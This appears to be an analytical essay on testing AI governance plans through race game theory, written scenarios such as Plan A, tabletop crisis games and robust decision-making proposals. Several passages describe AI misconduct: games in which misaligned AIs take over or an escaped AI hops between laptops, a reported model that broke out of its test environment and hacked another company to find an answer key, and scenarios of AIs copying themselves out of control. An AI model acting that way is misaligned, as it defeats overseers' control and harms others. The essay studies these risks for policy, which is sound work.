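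- *L* is the cost of losing control of the AI, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser benefits just as much) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- *Δ* is the frontrunner's lead.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed helps.

One of their cases has *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If the countries are level, racing against a pausing rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The table shows what their formulas give for this case when only *L* changes. A safe win scores 100.

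| *L* | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 57.2 | 27.5 | 6.0 | Both race |
| 1.5 | 50 | 51.1 | 20.0 | −0.2 | Both race |
| 1.7 | 50 | 48.6 | 17.0 | −2.6 | Both pause, or both race |
| 5 | 50 | 8.2 | −32.5 | −43.1 | Both pause, or both race |
| 9 | 50 | −40.9 | −92.5 | −92.1 | Both pause |

A mutual pause becomes an equilibrium when *L* reaches about 1.59, and a mutual race stops being one at about 8.86. For level countries, the general condition for a stable pause is

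*L* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))/0.3 − 1

Lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 1.59 to 0.81, because there is less to win. Raising *σ* to 0.2 reduces it to 0.76, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

An analyst who tested only evenly matched countries would miss that a lead makes a mutual pause harder to start but easier to rely on once the danger is great enough. With *Δ* = 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both countries paused. It is content to pause, but the laggard has little to lose by racing, so a mutual pause now requires an *L* of at least 3.56. Above that level, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium.

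### Firms that can slow down and speed up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from zero to one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. Firms that "pace" stay level with safety knowledge and run no risk of disaster.

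The simplest case has a constant rate of disaster, *λ*, whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and *λ* is the price. Permanent pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

A firm gives up more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless, because the rival doesn't slow down too. Racing is an equilibrium until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. When the danger grows with the distance from safety, the same two conditions apply to an equivalent constant rate.

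Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. At an equivalent rate of 0.9, both pacing and racing are possible. With their discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing 0.345, but neither firm can get the better result by slowing down alone. If the danger were constant at 0.9 and safety research sped up from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper threshold would fall to 0.8 and only pacing would remain possible.

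Fudenberg and Koh also allow for progress that stays hidden until a firm deploys it. With the same values and constant danger, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives as 0.09 units of time at *λ* = 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. An info-gap analyst would calculate a similar quantity. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

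### Why smooth payoffs lead to a cliff edge

As *L* rises from 1.5 to 1.7 in the superintelligence race, no payoff changes by more than 3 points, but racing against a pausing rival goes from slightly better than pausing to slightly worse. If both countries respond by switching from racing to pausing, the chance of catastrophe drops from 15% to zero, and each country's payoff rises from about 19 to 50. The outcome can jump like this even though the payoffs change smoothly, because each country picks the better option, however small the difference.

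The position of the cliff depends on where the players start. Countries that are already pausing have no reason to start racing until *L* falls below 1.59, while countries that are already racing could continue until *L* passes 8.86. A small change in conditions could therefore end an agreement, and reversing the change might not restore it.

Restraint fails in this model when the danger looks smaller. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the cost they perceive. Suppose the true *L* is 3 but both governments believe it is 1.5. They will race, and each will score −2.5 instead of 50. A stress test therefore needs separate inputs for the actual and perceived danger.

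The cliff shows up in some measures but not others. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with constant danger, racing and pacing are worth exactly the same to the firms at *λ* = 0.5, so an analyst who tracked only profits would miss the cliff. But the chance of disaster within two units of time is 63% if the firms race and zero if they pace.

The 19-month limit in Gan's model of an AI pause is a similar jump. Each country's payoff from cooperating, net of monitoring costs, falls from 1.64 at the start to 1.30 at month 12, 1.04 at month 18 and 0.70 at month 24. The payoff falls gradually, but the agreement stops being worthwhile once the payoff drops below 1.00, the value of a race.

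But greater danger doesn't always favour restraint. In another version of Gan's model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing, so its threat to race in response isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research the threat becomes credible, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. An analyst who used only one of these models could be wrong about whether greater danger encourages or discourages restraint.

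### What smooths the edge

**Partial restraint.** Roussel and colleagues let each country choose only between a full pause and a race with a 15% risk. They argue that this is closer to how governments decide, though they suggest adding a middle option. Under their formulas, if the countries are level, *L* = 2 and the rival pauses, a country scores 50 by pausing, 45 by racing and 53 by accepting a 5% risk. A pause can therefore erode through small violations even when neither country would gain by racing outright.

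If both countries could choose any level of risk, the only equilibrium in this case would be for each to accept a risk of

0.8 − 0.2*L*

or zero if this is negative. The risk would fall steadily from 60% at *L* = 1 to zero at *L* = 4, with no cliff edge. But a gradual slope isn't necessarily safer. At *L* = 2, the risk would be 40%, compared with either 15% or zero when the countries have only two options.

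**Gradual risk.** If danger builds up slowly, firms that have moved ahead of safety can wait for it to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an equivalent rate of 0.9, two firms that are level with each other will wait if they are no more than about 0.65 units ahead of safety. If the full danger appears as soon as they get ahead, the limit is about 0.06. An agreement that begins late therefore has a much better chance of working when risk is gradual, although beyond the limit both firms still race permanently. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

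**Repeated play.** Abraham and colleagues also let countries earn returns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. With the invented values above and *c* = 10, caution falls 6 points short of being an equilibrium in a single round. If the countries commit to a pace until AGI arrives, higher returns from caution can make up the difference. When AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each round, caution has to return at least 6 points more per round than accelerating alone. When the chance is 10%, 0.67 points more is enough.

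Repetition can sustain cooperation only if each side can also see what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, high danger makes each firm willing to stop only if its rival stops. When the firms can't observe each other well, each tries to outlast the other.

When many developers join an agreement, each may have a different breaking point. They may then leave one at a time, so the agreement weakens gradually instead of collapsing all at once. But if each departure makes the next more tempting, the first can bring down the whole agreement. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that can split their resources between speed and safety in any proportion. It finds that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk. Having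 more developers might therefore make the decline more gradual but the outcome worse.

People don't always switch when the better option changes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing a two-player race. Unsafe moves were faster, but they increased the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. In theory, players should start with unsafe moves when the maximum is 10% or 60%, and with safe moves when it is 90%. But unsafe choices were about as common at 90% as at 60%.

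In the best-fitting model, people imitated successful strategies only weakly. If another strategy earned 10 points more in a game with a prize of 100, they would adopt it about 52% of the time, whereas with strong imitation they would almost always adopt it. Weak imitation smooths average play, but unsafe play could still spread. When participants were level in the race and had just played safe, their odds of choosing an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This result came from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

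Some players may not be human. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and reports that leading language models play more extreme policies than people do. Governments that relied on such models for advice might switch more abruptly.

### What the modellers varied

| Model | How the parameters vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | All together, through an inequality | Two equal countries with two options each |
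| Roussel and colleagues | Cost and lead together in each plot, with *W* and *σ* changed one at a time between plots | A 15% risk from racing, and a single decision |
| Fudenberg and Koh | All together by proof, then safety speed, danger and patience one at a time | Two firms, and safety research that they cannot speed up |
| Gan | Monitoring cost and response time together, most others one at a time | What each country stands to gain or lose, in most runs |

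Gan's joint test shows that the effect of a delay in responding to cheating depends on the cost of monitoring. A two-month delay shortens the agreement from 18.9 months to 10.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the same delay shortens it from 31.8 months to 25.4. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even with an immediate response.

An inequality can describe failure more accurately than the boxes used in scenario discovery. The RAND condition depends on the product of two quantities, so its boundary is curved. A box could only approximate that boundary, while the inequality classifies every case correctly if the model is correct.

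Unlike analysts who use robust decision making, the modellers in these studies ask what rational players would do, not how to repair a strategy that someone might adopt. They also fix the players' options in advance. Neither Abraham and colleagues nor Roussel and colleagues let a country sign an agreement and honour only half of it. None of the modellers ran their game over a wide ensemble of scenarios to find which combinations of assumptions most often cause restraint to fail.

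Analysts using one of these models in an ensemble would also have to specify which equilibrium the players reach when two are possible, because the model doesn't determine it. If they always assumed the better one, they would count many futures as successes even though the countries might race in them. They would do better to run both and report how much of the plan's apparent success depends on trust.

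### The case for small models

Abraham and colleagues chose a model with few parameters so that people who disagree about AI policy could use it as common ground. They argue that it helps to separate dangers that come from the technology from those that come from countries' incentives, which cooperation might change. Roussel and colleagues add that extra detail can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable. A reader can check the RAND condition in a few minutes, but few could check a simulation with dozens of inputs.

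Exact solutions can also cover strategies that nobody thought to program, whereas a simulation can test only the strategies someone tried. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the danger is low and two firms that start level with safety discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome. No combination of promises and credible threats could prevent it.

With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the proof requires a discount rate above 4.5, but Fudenberg and Koh's examples use 3. At that lower rate, they can still rule out permanent pacing when the danger is low, but they can't rule out all other arrangements. They also assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model can't represent a plan that uses a slowdown to do more safety research.

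Large simulations can include such details, as well as hidden chips and leaked research, but analysts then have to sample the results instead of proving them. The two approaches can be combined, as when Gan solved a small game exactly but used a simulation of AI progress to calculate one of its inputs, the time a secret programme would need to catch up. Small models also take so little computing power that analysts could test the same agreement in several of them. If the agreement held in one and failed in another, they would know which assumption about the players to examine next.

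## Testing AI plans with written scenarios and crisis games

Game theorists decide in advance what options each country or company has. People who write scenarios or play crisis games can add options or participants as the story develops, but they examine very few futures. In this section, a scenario is a story about a single future, whereas in scenario discovery it is a set of conditions shared by many futures in which a plan fails.

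Much of this work on AI comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced Plan A. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It has since begun using stories to test policies.

### Asking what happens next

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) asks anyone who proposes an AI policy to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that all the people and governments in the story are already doing what best serves their interests. The paper considers it a serious warning about the policy if nobody can write such a story. Writing one is a minimum requirement and is not enough to justify adopting the policy.

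One of the group's examples is a law that makes AI developers strictly liable for harm. Suppose it is 2027, and the leading American company is using an AI to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the American company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it loses its lead. Liability may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to resolve this dilemma.

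Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reply that this is the wrong story, because in the one they expect, the courts survive to enforce the law. The group accepts that reply. For modest policies like this one, it suggests working out how far the expected story has to change before the policy matters, and how likely that change is. An analyst using scenario discovery would ask much the same question about an ensemble.

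The group also caught a mistake this way. Its draft of Plan A had the United States and China agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and this changed what they recommend governments do now. A computer model could easily have missed the problem, because its builders might have included the accuracy of inspections as an uncertain input without asking when the equipment would be ready.

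A reader of the post objected to the equilibrium test because some leaders act on ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted the American president on television, American policy might change even though the two countries' incentives stayed the same. The group had already allowed for irrational behaviour as long as the writer gives a reason for it. That rule is sensible, but the writer still has to guess which irrational act to include.

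### What Plan A assumes and what it tests

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* partly as a test of its own recommendations. It assumes that governments carry out the main ones, then tries to predict what would follow. In the scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in 2029 and carry it out imperfectly and only just in time.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the story, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart America when it suits them. The authors therefore had to argue that China would consent. They think China would fear AI for many of the same reasons as the United States, and would welcome an enforced tie in a race it was losing.

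The plan's main load-bearing assumptions get different kinds of support:

| Assumption | How the authors handle it | What they expect if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The US government wants a long slowdown | They stipulate it | A race, with at most a few months to spare for safety |
| China accepts a deal | They argue that a deal would serve its interests | A race, possibly with American sabotage of Chinese AI |
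| Secret projects are too slow to win | They write a side story about one and calculate its progress | A secret project overtakes the public ones |
| Regulators recognise dangerous AI | They write a side story in which regulators get it wrong | Companies deploy a dangerous AI that officials believe is safe |
| The agreement lasts | It does in the main story, but the plan includes measures for a collapse | Both sides destroy the data centres built under the deal |
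| Guarded AIs help to solve alignment | They predict it | The pause continues |

They wrote short scenarios for the alternatives too. In Plan D, companies race at full speed. In Plan C, the United States uses its lead of a few months to work on safety, and in Plan B it also tries to hold China back. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo says that negotiations fail in all three because the United States will not let China check American compliance. The stories at least identify one concession that the authors think a deal would require.

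The side story about cheating has China hide a project beneath a hydroelectric power station. It includes calculations of how much electricity the project would need, how China could smuggle in the chips and how fast the research would go. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the conclusion that the project's chance of victory in this story is below 10%, so it would not be worth attempting. The reader disagrees, because China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project never won, by slowing America down. This is a fair objection to the claim about China's incentives, but it weakens the claim about safety less, since the plan was designed on the assumption that both sides would cheat as much as they could.

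Kokotajlo is more worried about regulators. He thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because officials approve a dangerous AI, most probably in the first few years, before they have much experience. To help them, research would be made public under the plan so that rival companies and academics can point out dangers. Even so, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if the world adopts the plan. He advises anyone who is very afraid of regulators' mistakes to prefer Plan S, which shuts down AI development altogether.

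One critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan is only half a deal because it contains no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo describes the arrangement in similar terms but defends it as realistic. The countries agree to let one another see what they are doing, and then argue about each case as it comes up. If a Chinese company developed an AI that learned dangerously fast on the job and the Chinese regulator approved it, the United States could complain, impose tariffs or, if frightened enough, destroy the data centres. Great powers may well behave this way, but the plan is hard to stress-test because it has no decision rule for analysts to vary.

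Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, saw no scenario in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader thought politicians would have the legal power and a strong motive to do so, and doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership of the companies. An option like this is easy to overlook in a model with a fixed list of players and moves, and apparently in a story too, but readers can spot it in a story without technical training.

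Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says that nobody has publicly gamed out a rival plan in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and calls for a large set of competing scenarios. Until these exist, comparisons between plans will be lopsided, because critics can find more faults in a detailed plan like Plan A than in a vaguer one.

### If the agreement comes late, covers less or breaks

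In the story, the 2029 agreement comes about a year before the intelligence explosion would otherwise begin. But Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. On that estimate, there is at least an even chance that the agreement would come after full automation, when he thinks the situation would already be much worse.

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He changed his mind mostly because of other people's feedback, and he agrees with part of a published critique by Richard Ngo, who objected that the plan too readily assumes countries won't regulate AI unless their rivals do. One possible first step would limit research and training to 20% of a company's computing budget, compared with perhaps half today. Kokotajlo guesses that this would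 slow progress by 25 to 50%. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. The group has not worked this version out in detail, but some of the benefit would arrive even if China never signed, which is an advantage for a plan that may be only partly carried out.

Late monitoring equipment would be less serious than a late agreement. If governments signed before the equipment was ready, inspectors could visit the data centres and check that the chips were cold and switched off. A crash programme would then need 6 to 18 months to get new, transparent data centres working. The delay would be very expensive, but it would not let anyone race ahead in secret.

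Under Plan A, companies publish nearly everything that happens in their research data centres. Kokotajlo thinks this is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would be good enough. In roughly two of the group's tabletop games, the players agreed to limit computing power but not to reveal what they used it for. Because the limit was so crude, they set it very low, and few researchers could work with advanced AIs. Several years later they had made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the limits, AI advanced quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

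These games are the closest thing to a test of partial achievement that the group has described, and in them the partly achieved plan failed abruptly. But the players dropped transparency and cut computing power severely, and then an election removed a government that supported the agreement. Nobody can tell from two games whether a looser limit with ordinary audits would have held, or whether the plan with full transparency would have survived the same election.

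*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. If the deal did collapse, Kokotajlo thinks the two sides would probably destroy each other's new data centres. He thinks the world would then be no worse off than if there had been no deal, and possibly better off, because researchers would have learned more about AI in the meantime.

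Forethought doubts that governments would retaliate, partly because they would lose their own data centres. If the United States broke the deal, retaliating might also weaken China's position. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything built under the deal, they would be left with the chips they had stored beforehand, and the United States would have about ten times as many as China. They would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might mean destroying most of the physical economy. Adding more countries would complicate retaliation further. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

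An invented calculation shows how the threat could weaken over time. Suppose a country would lose 100 points in an AI catastrophe and 30 points if its data centres were destroyed, and that destroying everyone's data centres would certainly prevent the catastrophe. The country should act if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%. Ten years later, its economy depends so heavily on AI that it would lose 60 points without its data centres, so it will tolerate any risk up to 60%. Meanwhile, the extra computing power has made a collapse more dangerous.

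Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and would grow. He wants it to be high so that governments don't destroy each other's data centres over a trade dispute. He argues that if they hesitated because an AI project seemed likely to be safe, the situation would still be better than today's race, since by assumption the danger would not look extreme. But the danger could be extreme without looking so. He thinks the most likely cause of failure is that officials mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one, and the same mistake would stop them from destroying the data centres. The safeguard would therefore tend to fail in the same futures where the regulators had already failed, so testing the two assumptions separately would make the plan look safer than it is.

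Forethought would rather stop the growth of computing power and let software improve slowly. Governments could switch from this approach to building data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to tear down data centres they had already built. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but still leans towards data centres, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. With spare computing power, developers could also adopt a safety method that was, say, ten times less efficient. This is essentially the earlier choice between Build and Cap, and it again depends on how likely the agreement is to last.

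### Acting out the crisis

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop games, according to 80,000 Hours. Each player plays a president, a company, an AI or some other actor, and tries to act as that actor realistically would. Most games start a few months before AI automates AI research, and their six or seven turns cover about a year.

The games tend to go badly. The United States and China race each other, and so do the American companies, while the president and the companies struggle for power. Other countries notice too late that they are about to lose all influence. By the end, people have put AIs in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. Whether the AIs do so depends largely on whether the person playing them has decided that they are misaligned. The number of takeovers in these games is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of a real one, but the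 steps by which people hand over control are still informative.

Leaders in these games often hesitate as the situation gets out of control, until an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre persuades them to shut everything down, usually too late. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they did not expect to be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster.

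Three or four games ended in a situation that would be hard to find with the race models described earlier, because none of those models includes an AI that has escaped from every country's control. In these games, an escaped AI was moving from one set of laptops to another. It had frightened governments into reaching an international agreement and closing most data centres, while the United States, China or both ran a secret project on smuggled chips. The games ran out of time at this point, so nobody knows whether the agreement would have held, but they suggest that the designers of an agreement should plan for an escaped AI as a participant.

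In another game, the AIs ended up aligned, but an American dictator divided the world with Xi Jinping despite protests from Europe and much of the American public. This outcome would have counted as a success in a stress test that measured only the chance of an AI takeover.

About ten of the games began with the United States and China already informally agreed on something like Plan A, leaving the players to work out the details. These games went much better on average, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the details of Plan A were responsible. They also began with two governments that wanted to cooperate, which might have improved the results under many other plans.

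Ten games is also a very small sample for estimating how often the plan fails. If three had ended badly, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, even if the games were a random sample of possible futures. They are far from random, because the same group designed them all and every one began after the hardest political step.

Intelligence Rising, another role-playing game about the AI race, has a longer published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Poor cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of AI development. The similar patterns in a separate game offer some reassurance. But the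 designers of the two games share many concerns about AI, and facilitators' memories of what usually happens are weaker evidence than a count of games played under deliberately varied conditions.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises concentrate on a single government. Participants play senior American officials who must decide how to respond to an invented crisis involving very advanced AI. This format works well for finding out whether officials know who has the authority to act, and how long they argue before using it. It is less suited to testing an agreement between rivals, because the organisers have to write the other side's reactions in advance unless someone plays that side.

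### Scenarios with the policy left out

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, built from six critical uncertainties. It updates a set of scenarios that the office developed in 2023 to help policymakers plan. The scenarios leave out British policy so that officials can test a policy of their own against each future.

In XLRM terms, the British scenarios contain uncertainties but no levers. Plan A's main story combines the two, so it explains one policy better than they do but is a poor way to test another. Testing a British licensing law in the world of Plan A would require rewriting much of the story, because most of its events follow from the deal.

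The separation also makes such scenarios better suited to testing policies that respond to the future than policies meant to change it. A policy as large as an international slowdown would change how fast AI advances and how well countries get on, which are the kinds of things these scenarios hold fixed.

If each of the six uncertainties had three possible values, there would be 729 combinations, so the five scenarios would also cover less than 1% of them. A policy that worked in all five might fail in many of the others. If it failed in only one, the cause would be hard to identify, as with the fiscal scenarios of Dynan and colleagues.

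### What the detail is worth

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on 20 independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%. Yet detail tends to make a scenario more believable, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project warns that writers are vulnerable to it too. The project also admits that a story doesn't show which details the rest of it depends on, or how confident its writers are in each. A story has to show an event such as the government nationalising an AI company as either happening or not, even if its writers think the probability is 38%.

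*AI 2027* illustrates this. Kokotajlo thinks events are still broadly following the scenario, but its account of 2026 includes nothing as serious as the incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find an answer key. In the scenario, the leading AI company also captures the US government, whereas the actual administration has been more willing to confront the companies than he expected. A policy designed closely around the scenario would have been based on the wrong relationship between the government and the companies.

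The group replies that detail exposes the gaps that abstract arguments hide. Writing a story may create false confidence, but not writing one leaves even more confusion. The group also recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points, and favours policies that would work in other plausible worlds.

Each side of this argument is right about different findings. The missing verification technology would be a problem in almost any story in which rivals agree to limit AI, so it matters little that the authors noticed it in an improbable one. The conclusion about liability depends much more on the story, because it assumes a close race and an AI that may be misaligned. Writers can test how much a finding depends on its story by changing the surrounding details and seeing whether the finding still holds. This is similar to what an analyst does with an ensemble, but it is done by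 hand and is far slower.

A few stories, however detailed, cannot show where a fallback becomes better than the plan. Suppose two stories about the invented plan P both assume 90% coverage and research at the expected rate. In one, the slowdown lasts ten years and succeeds. In the other, it collapses after two and a half years, and the fallback would have been better for the world. A reader would learn that length matters, but not that the fallback is better only below four years. The stories would be consistent with both a plan that declines gradually and one that collapses after year nine. More stories would not necessarily help, because they might all test the plan under similar conditions, as the three families of scenarios in RAND's sustainability study did.

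A simulation could find that boundary in seconds, but only for the inputs its builders thought to include. The formula for plan P leaves out three things that came up in the games and stories: a president who lifts the limits after an election, an escaped AI, and a delay while a government decides whether a violation is serious enough to justify wrecking its own economy. Even a few days could be too long, so the length of that delay may be as important an input as the number of hidden chips.

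## Proposals to use these methods on AI governance, and the obstacles

A simulation that included the surprises from games and stories would be a tougher test of an AI plan than a simulation or a story alone. Several people have suggested ways to use robust decision making or related methods in AI governance, but nobody seems to have built much yet.

### A simulated world of competing actors

A three-step proposal from 2023 starts from an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors each follow their own rules and affect one another.

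The first is to build the model. For existential risk, the agents would include AI developers, national regulators, international bodies, the public and the AI systems themselves. Developers might push towards superintelligence, regulators might tighten or loosen the rules, and some AI systems might improve themselves. The modellers would then check that these behaviours produce believable results.

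The second step is to connect the model to a search algorithm. Analysts first sort the model's contents under the XLRM headings. The uncertainties might include the number of secret AI projects and the public's willingness to push back. The levers might include licences, audits and chips that save copies of the AI they are training so that inspectors can check the copies. An evolutionary algorithm tries many combinations of levers, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats. Policies have several goals, so the algorithm drops a policy only if another is better on at least one goal and at least as good on the rest. Suppose policy A cuts risk by 40% at a cost of 10, B cuts it by 60% at a cost of 30, and C cuts it by 35% at a cost of 15. The algorithm drops C, because A is both cheaper and more effective, and leaves people to choose between A and B.

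The third step is exploratory analysis. Analysts look for futures that go badly, have the algorithm find good policies for each, and then test those policies in tens of thousands of other futures.

The author called the examples rough and preliminary and did not build the model. When a reader asked what it would imply for priorities, the author said this was hard to say until someone had formally modelled the problem.

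An algorithm could find combinations that nobody would think of, whereas the sustainability team had to come up with the Safety Valve. But it would just as readily pick combinations that only look good because of mistakes in the model. If the modellers assumed that audits always catch violations, the algorithm would favour plans that rely heavily on audits. As with plan P's formula, adding more futures would never reveal the mistake.

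### Models for policy organisations

A 2026 proposal would instead help AI policy organisations test their own strategies, either with free software they could adapt or through a consultancy that would adapt it for them. Some of the questions concern very specific situations. If China besieged Taiwan, for example, an organisation might have two days to get a prepared policy to the right officials, and the policy it offered might depend on which party was about to take power.

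Such situations have too many combinations for a handful of written scenarios to cover, according to the proposal. It lists three kinds of Chinese action against Taiwan, four possible outcomes for the island's chip production and three preparations that the United States may or may not have made. These factors alone produce 96 combinations.

The proposal's author had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance and called this a blind spot. This overlooked Sytsma's study of automation incentives, but there may still be no such modelling of catastrophic risk. The author also noted that most policy organisations may not have the time to use modelling software, a problem that better software would not solve.

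### A registry of emergency plans

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that set capability thresholds at which a company must add safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these policies implicitly assume prevention will work, and say too little about how companies, governments and others would respond together if it failed. Even if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous incidents, the chance that at least one of 100 independent incidents gets through is about 63%.

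Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios, such as an AI that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
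3. The authority compares the plans, points out gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing resources. Companies might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

In a hypothetical case that the comparison could catch, an AI company files a plan to investigate a suspected escape for 72 hours before telling anyone, and a cloud provider files a plan to isolate the affected machines within four hours of a warning. Each plan may look sensible by itself, but together they leave the AI free for up to 76 hours.

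Mengesha models the idea on arrangements in other fields, including the rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks and the international scale for classifying nuclear accidents. A basic version would need only scenarios, willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. It could begin in one country or between two, and Mengesha argues that even partial participation would help by reducing uncertainty about what others will do.

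This is plausible for sharing information, where each new participant adds something. Containing an escaped AI is different, because the AI could move to the one cloud provider that never joined. As participation falls, the same registry could therefore become less useful gradually for sharing information but suddenly for containment. The registry would also cover few futures, although modellers could use the filed plans as rules for the actors in a simulation.

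### Triggers for action or for review

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), advises governments to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of planning around a predicted date. Its summary calls for explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

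In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what the thresholds mean, and that the right response depends on circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

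The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and officials then decide what to do. But the history of ignored milestones can also support committing to a response in advance, since governments may have done little partly because they had made no such commitment. A review could also lead to little action. One compromise would be a default response that takes effect after, say, 60 days unless officials give reasons for choosing another.

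Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, also favour leaving regulators some discretion, because detailed rules cannot anticipate every situation. They see advantages in the European Union's power to revise parts of its AI Act without having specified what evidence would justify a change. However, discretion allows early action without ensuring it, and they also want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, such as interim results from safety tests, when waiting for certainty could make action useless.

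Robert Lempert's recent work is more about who should take part. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that expert predictions can undermine trust when everyone is sure to be surprised. He wants experts to use several models and to work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. He writes about the transformation of society in general, though his essay *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025) lists disruptive new technologies among its causes for concern. His advice suits AI governance well, but following it would require willing participants and models for them to use.

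### Has anyone already done it?

A search of the preprint server arXiv and a general web search in late 2026 found no info-gap analysis of an AI governance strategy. Another arXiv search found no full robust decision making study of catastrophic AI risk. These three searches would have missed unpublished government work and could easily have missed studies that use other names for the methods. None of them covered scenario discovery or adaptive pathways, so a study applying either method to AI may well exist.

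Other evidence of a gap is weak too. RAND lists water, energy and coastal resilience as examples of where it uses robust decision making, but this list also leaves out Sytsma's work on AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) mentions the method, so researchers concerned with AI risk do at least know about it.

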